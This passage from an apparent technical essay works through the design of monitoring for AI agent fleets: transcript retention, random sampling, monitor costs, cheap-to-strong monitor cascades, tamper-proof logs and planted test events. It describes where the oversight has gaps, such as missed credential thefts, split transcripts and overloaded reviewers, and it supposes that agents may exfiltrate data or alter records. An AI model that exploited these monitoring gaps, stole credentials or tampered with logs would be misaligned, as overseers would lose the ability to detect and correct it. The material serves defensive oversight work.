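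In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned what to look for and then searched their old runs for it. That kind of search requires keeping every run, which the fifth design does for only 90 days. After that it keeps only the runs that the monitor flagged, so, like the list of 1,000, it omits dangerous runs that the monitor missed. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged runs for the full two years would partly fix this and take an extra 6.4 TB of storage.

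### Random baseline samples in use

Platforms that look for banned videos and images have faced this problem longer than companies that run agents. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. Plain random samples often contained no violations of the rarer rules, so YouTube uses a classifier's scores to choose which videos people review.

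Liu shows that, for a precise estimate, the sampling rate should be proportional to the square root of the chance that a video is bad. Suppose one in 100 high-scoring runs in the fleet is dangerous, and one in a million low-scoring ones. The high-scoring runs are 10,000 times as risky, so the operator should sample them at 100 times the rate. With a higher ratio, the operator would learn too little about the low-scoring group, which is so large that even a tiny rate of danger in it matters.

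Scores estimated from past reviews can also create a lasting blind spot. If earlier samples happened to contain no violations among low-scoring videos, a simple method estimates the risk there as zero and never samples that group again, so nobody finds the violation that would correct the estimate. People who upload banned videos also learn what the classifier misses.

Liu's solution is to choose a fixed share of the sample at random, usually 10% to 50%, and the rest by score. If the fleet's reviewers check 1,000 runs a day and the random share is 10%, they get 100 random runs and 900 high-scoring ones. No reviewed run then counts for more than ten times what it would in a plain random sample of the same size, so one odd run can't dominate the estimate.

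This only works if people review the random runs. Liu points out that reviewers who start with the highest scores tend to run out of time before reaching the low ones. An operator could avoid this by setting aside time for random runs first, although a reviewer with urgent alerts waiting may find that hard to accept.

Pinterest has run a similar system every day for over a year, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues report that choosing items partly by risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. When they simulated a worsening risk score, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but their margins of error grew by up to 63%. Because the sampling is partly random, a failing risk score shows up as wider margins of error, whereas a list of the highest scores would simply miss more violations.

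### Storage and reading costs

Storage is cheap. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists a rate that works out at about $0.02 per gigabyte a month for its standard class in a single region. At that price, the storage bill for each design is:

| Design | Storage cost a month |
|---|---|
| 1% random sample | $17 |
| Errors and slow runs | $84 |
| 1,000 highest-scored | $2 |
| 1,000 highest-scored and 1% random | $18 |
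| Everything for 90 days, flagged runs for two years | $1,700 |

Saving each run as a separate file adds $5 a day. A slower class of storage, with a 90-day minimum, costs a fifth as much per gigabyte. But writing each file costs four times as much, and reading the whole archive once would cost about $1,700, as much as a month of standard storage.

Reading is far more expensive. The fleet produces 50 billion tokens a day. Anthropic's *Pricing* offers half price for work that can wait, and OpenAI's list from September 2026 has a similar discount. The table uses those lower rates, and a wage of $50 an hour for reviewers, which is only a guess:

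| Daily cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Storing every transcript for 90 days | $56 |
| Reading every run with Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $2,500 |
| People checking 1,000 flags | $4,200 |
| Reading every run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $50,000 |
| Reading every run with Claude Fable 5.2 | $200,000 |
| Reading every run with GPT-6 Astra | $250,000 |

Reading the runs with even the cheapest models costs about 45 times as much as storing them, and Fable 5.2 costs more than 3,500 times as much. These figures exclude the monitor's own output. With Haiku or Fable, a 200-token explanation for each run adds 2%, and writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand adds 20%. An operator who deletes transcripts to save money is therefore cutting one of the smallest costs. Spending depends much more on which model reads the runs and how many it reads.

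Model prices have fallen quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna was cut from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens on July 30, 2026. The newer GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. A company that decided early in 2026 that it couldn't afford to read every run has reason to recalculate the cost.

Long runs can still be expensive. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so a 200,000-token run costs 20 times as much to read as a 50,000-token one. Cutting the longer run into three pieces of under 100,000 tokens each would reduce that cost by four-fifths, but as explained earlier, it can split the evidence of a theft between pieces.

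Monitoring runs while they are still going also costs more. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reread the whole transcript so far each time the agent acts. For a 50-step run with 1,000 tokens a step, that means reading

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

which is 25 times the length of the transcript. Because the total grows with the square of the number of steps, a run twice as long costs about four times as much. With Haiku at full price, the fleet would pay $127,500 a day. Caching, which gives a discount on text the model has already processed, would reduce this to about $18,500. That is seven times the cost of reading finished runs, but a finished-run monitor can't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker.

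### Using a cheap monitor to screen for a strong one

An operator can have a cheap monitor read every run and pass the most suspicious ones to a strong monitor. Suppose the cheap monitor is Haiku 5.5 and the strong one is Fable 5.2, with the following illustrative rates. The cheap monitor's top 1,000 runs a day include 90% of the dangerous ones, and its top 10,000 include 98%. The strong monitor flags 90% of the dangerous runs it reads. If it read every run, it would also flag 100 harmless ones a day, all of them among the cheap monitor's top 10,000. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 0.01% for the whole fleet but 1% for those 10,000 runs.

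| Arrangement | Model cost a day | Runs for people to check a day | Dangerous runs that reach people, of ten a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | $2,500 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Strong monitor alone | $200,000 | 100 | 9 |
| Cheap monitor passes on 1,000 runs | $2,700 | About 10 | 8.1 |
| Cheap monitor passes on 10,000 runs | $4,500 | About 100 | 8.8 |

Passing 10,000 runs on to the strong monitor gets almost the same result as having it read everything, for about 2% of the price. This also costs less overall than using the cheap monitor alone, because it saves 75 hours of human review a day.

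The saving barely depends on how many runs are dangerous, since nearly all the runs that the cheap monitor escalates are harmless. *StepShield* (2026) makes this point about a screen that checks each step against fixed text patterns. The screen classified 74.2% of steps and sent the rest to a language model, which cut the cost of monitoring by about three-quarters. But a pattern check could easily classify a request with a valid stolen token as harmless.

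Some evidence suggests that cheap monitors are nearly as good as expensive ones. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared several models as monitors on 100 runs labelled by hand for nine types of failure. GPT-4o-mini was right 94.9% of the time for $0.31, DeepSeek-V3.2 96.2% for $0.17, and GPT-5.4 96.4% for $4.89. However, the runs were attempts at maths problems and multiple-choice questions, and none of the failures resembled a theft. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a monitor that never reported a failure would score well if most of the correct answers were "no failure".

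If the cheap monitor doesn't detect a danger, the strong one never checks it. The operator can reduce this risk by also sending the strong monitor the random baseline sample, for another $2,000 a day. That could reveal a recurring danger that only the strong monitor detects. The operator could then rewrite the cheap monitor's instructions and rerun it on the stored transcripts. Rereading all 90 days would cost $225,000, so the operator should first search the text for something specific, such as the address that received the data. If the search found 10,000 matching runs, Fable could read them for $2,000.

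### Records that stay useful

The best of these designs will still fail if the stored records are incomplete or nobody can find the right one.

The operator should keep or delete each run whole, along with the runs linked to it. One task may involve a main agent and several helpers, each with its own transcript, and the helper that used a stolen token may not be the one that found it. The operator could make one decision per task, using an identifier that all its runs share, much as Dapper did for the parts of a trace. When the monitor flags a run, the operator should also keep other runs that used the same credential or read the same web page. Keeping 20 linked runs per flag would add 20 GB a day to the long-term store, about 2% of the fleet's daily output.

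Agents must not be able to change the records. A separate system should write them, using an account whose credentials no agent can reach. Cloud services let an operator lock a retention policy so that nobody, including an intruder with administrator access, can delete files early. To detect tampering, the operator can store each file's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) elsewhere, then recalculate it later and compare the two. At the rates in AWS's *Amazon S3* price list, checking all 90 million transcripts would cost about $425. The company can't erase a locked conversation at a user's request until the lock ends, so the lock should last no longer than the normal retention period.

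Labels should be easy to change, so the operator should store them apart from the transcript, along with each label's date, monitor version and reason. Dobi and colleagues record the model, prompt and policy versions behind every label, and they relabel old items when a policy changes so that the figures remain comparable. The fleet's operator could relabel 90 days of the random baseline sample with Haiku for about $2,250. AWS sells a feature that attaches up to 1 MB of notes to a stored file. It would suit labels, but the notes disappear when someone deletes the file, so an operator who wants to keep the labels longer needs a second copy.

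An alert should automatically put a hold on deleting the flagged run, its linked runs and any server logs that show what the agent did outside its own transcript. The hold should start before anyone judges whether the alert is real. Pinterest treats an unexpected rise in violations as suspect until it has relabelled the same items and experts have checked the most influential ones. That is a sensible way to avoid false trends, but with agents the operator should save the records first and check the labels afterwards. Holds can become a way to keep everything forever, so each one should expire after perhaps 60 days unless a named person renews it. Cost is rarely a reason to delay a hold, since even suspending all deletion across the fleet for a month would add only about $560 to the monthly storage bill.

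Every number on a dashboard should link to example transcripts, some chosen at random and some with the highest scores. If ten of 1,000 policy violations are severe, five random examples have only a 5% chance of including a severe one. The five highest-scored would probably include one, while the random ones show what a typical violation looks like. Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items, weights, labels and reasons behind each day's figure, so an analyst can trace a sudden change to the items that caused it. The links stop working once the transcripts expire, so the examples need to be kept for as long as anyone uses the figure.

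### Measuring the hit rate with planted test events

The 90% hit rate assumed above describes only the monitor. A theft can also go unnoticed because the log omits the token, the run is deleted, or a reviewer closes the alert. The operator can measure the whole process by planting test events and counting how many lead to the right response. For example, staff could leave a fake administrator token in a project and have an agent use it on a test server.

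The results might look like this for an operator who keeps the 1,000 highest-scored runs:

| Stage | Events remaining | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff plant the events | 200 | |
| The log includes the token | 190 | 10 never recorded |
| The run makes the day's top 1,000 | 171 | 19 recorded and then reduced away |
| A reviewer opens the run | 154 | 17 kept but not acted on |
| The reviewer reports it to the security team | 140 | 14 kept but not acted on |

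The monitor caught 171 of the 190 events it could have caught (90%), but the whole process caught only 70% of all events. The table also shows that spending money on alert handling could help more than spending it on the monitor. A better monitor could catch at most 19 more events, while better alert handling could catch 31 more.

The number of events to plant depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For a hit rate h and a margin of error e, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

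n = 1.96² × h(1 − h) / e²

If the hit rate is around 90%, a margin of five percentage points requires 139 planted events, and a margin of two points requires 865. If the hit rate is around 70%, a margin of five points requires 323. At 20 planted events a week, 139 would take seven weeks.

This formula breaks down when the monitoring catches everything. If it caught 20 out of 20, the formula would give a margin of zero. Liu discusses alternatives for such cases, including the Wilson interval, which puts the hit rate at 84% or more in this example. If the operator only wants to show that the hit rate is above some minimum m, and the monitoring catches every planted event, the number needed is ln 0.05 / ln m:

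| Minimum hit rate | Planted events needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

One miss increases the number needed to show 90% from 29 to 46.

These calculations treat each event as a separate test, but 200 copies of the same theft are closer to one test. The operator should vary the task, the wording and the type of credential, and report a separate hit rate for each kind of danger. It also helps if the people who invent the events haven't read the monitor's instructions, because they are more likely to think of something the instructions don't cover.

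The planted events have to pass through the real process. Adding a made-up transcript to the monitor's queue is easier than having an agent act, but it doesn't test whether the software logs the right details. Reviewers shouldn't know which events staff planted. The operator has to remove those events from the fleet's statistics afterwards, because at 20 a week they would outnumber the real dangerous runs two to one.

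Planting events may also make reviewers more alert. Only about one flag in 780 is real, so a reviewer could work for weeks without seeing a real one. With 20 planted events a week, about one flag in 260 would be either real or planted.

### Cost, privacy and reviewer overload

Monitoring agents costs little compared with running them. Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. A million such sessions a day would cost $580,000, and storing every transcript and having Haiku read it would add less than 0.5%. Many people in the industry nonetheless think that thorough monitoring is unaffordable. Mann (2026) warns in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor*, that the volume of data from agents could overwhelm budgets and infrastructure.

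The objection is stronger for companies that send all this data to a commercial monitoring service, which may charge much more than plain storage because it indexes the data for fast searching. These companies could send the service a summary of each run and keep the full transcripts in ordinary storage. The objection also holds for strong models, since having Fable read every run would add about a third to the fleet's bill.

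Privacy is a better argument against keeping everything, because it applies even when storage is cheap. How much to keep, and for how long, probably depends on the agents' work. Keeping everything for ninety days seems reasonable for agents that edit a company's own code, but is much harder to defend for agents that answer patients' messages. For those, the operator could keep only flagged runs and a small random sample, and accept that some dangers will be impossible to investigate later.

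Another option is to monitor conversations where they are stored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a planned service that will run automated safety checks on conversations kept in the customer's own systems. Hospitals and banks could then keep control of their records without giving up monitoring, but they would be responsible for retaining the conversations long enough for the checks.

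Reviewer overload is the most serious practical problem. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* rejects high false-alarm rates because the alarms would overwhelm the more resource-intensive checks that follow. Reviewing this fleet's flags would take 83 hours a day, or about 12 people reading for seven hours each, every day of the week, and almost every flag would be a false alarm. Reviewers would soon start closing alerts without reading them properly. In the example above, adding a strong second monitor reduces the work to about eight hours a day but misses a few more dangerous runs.

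The operator could also limit flags to the number that reviewers can read carefully, and store the remaining suspicious runs. The drawback is that nobody would act on the stored runs. But an investigator could still find them later, whereas an alert that a tired reviewer has marked as harmless may never get a second look.
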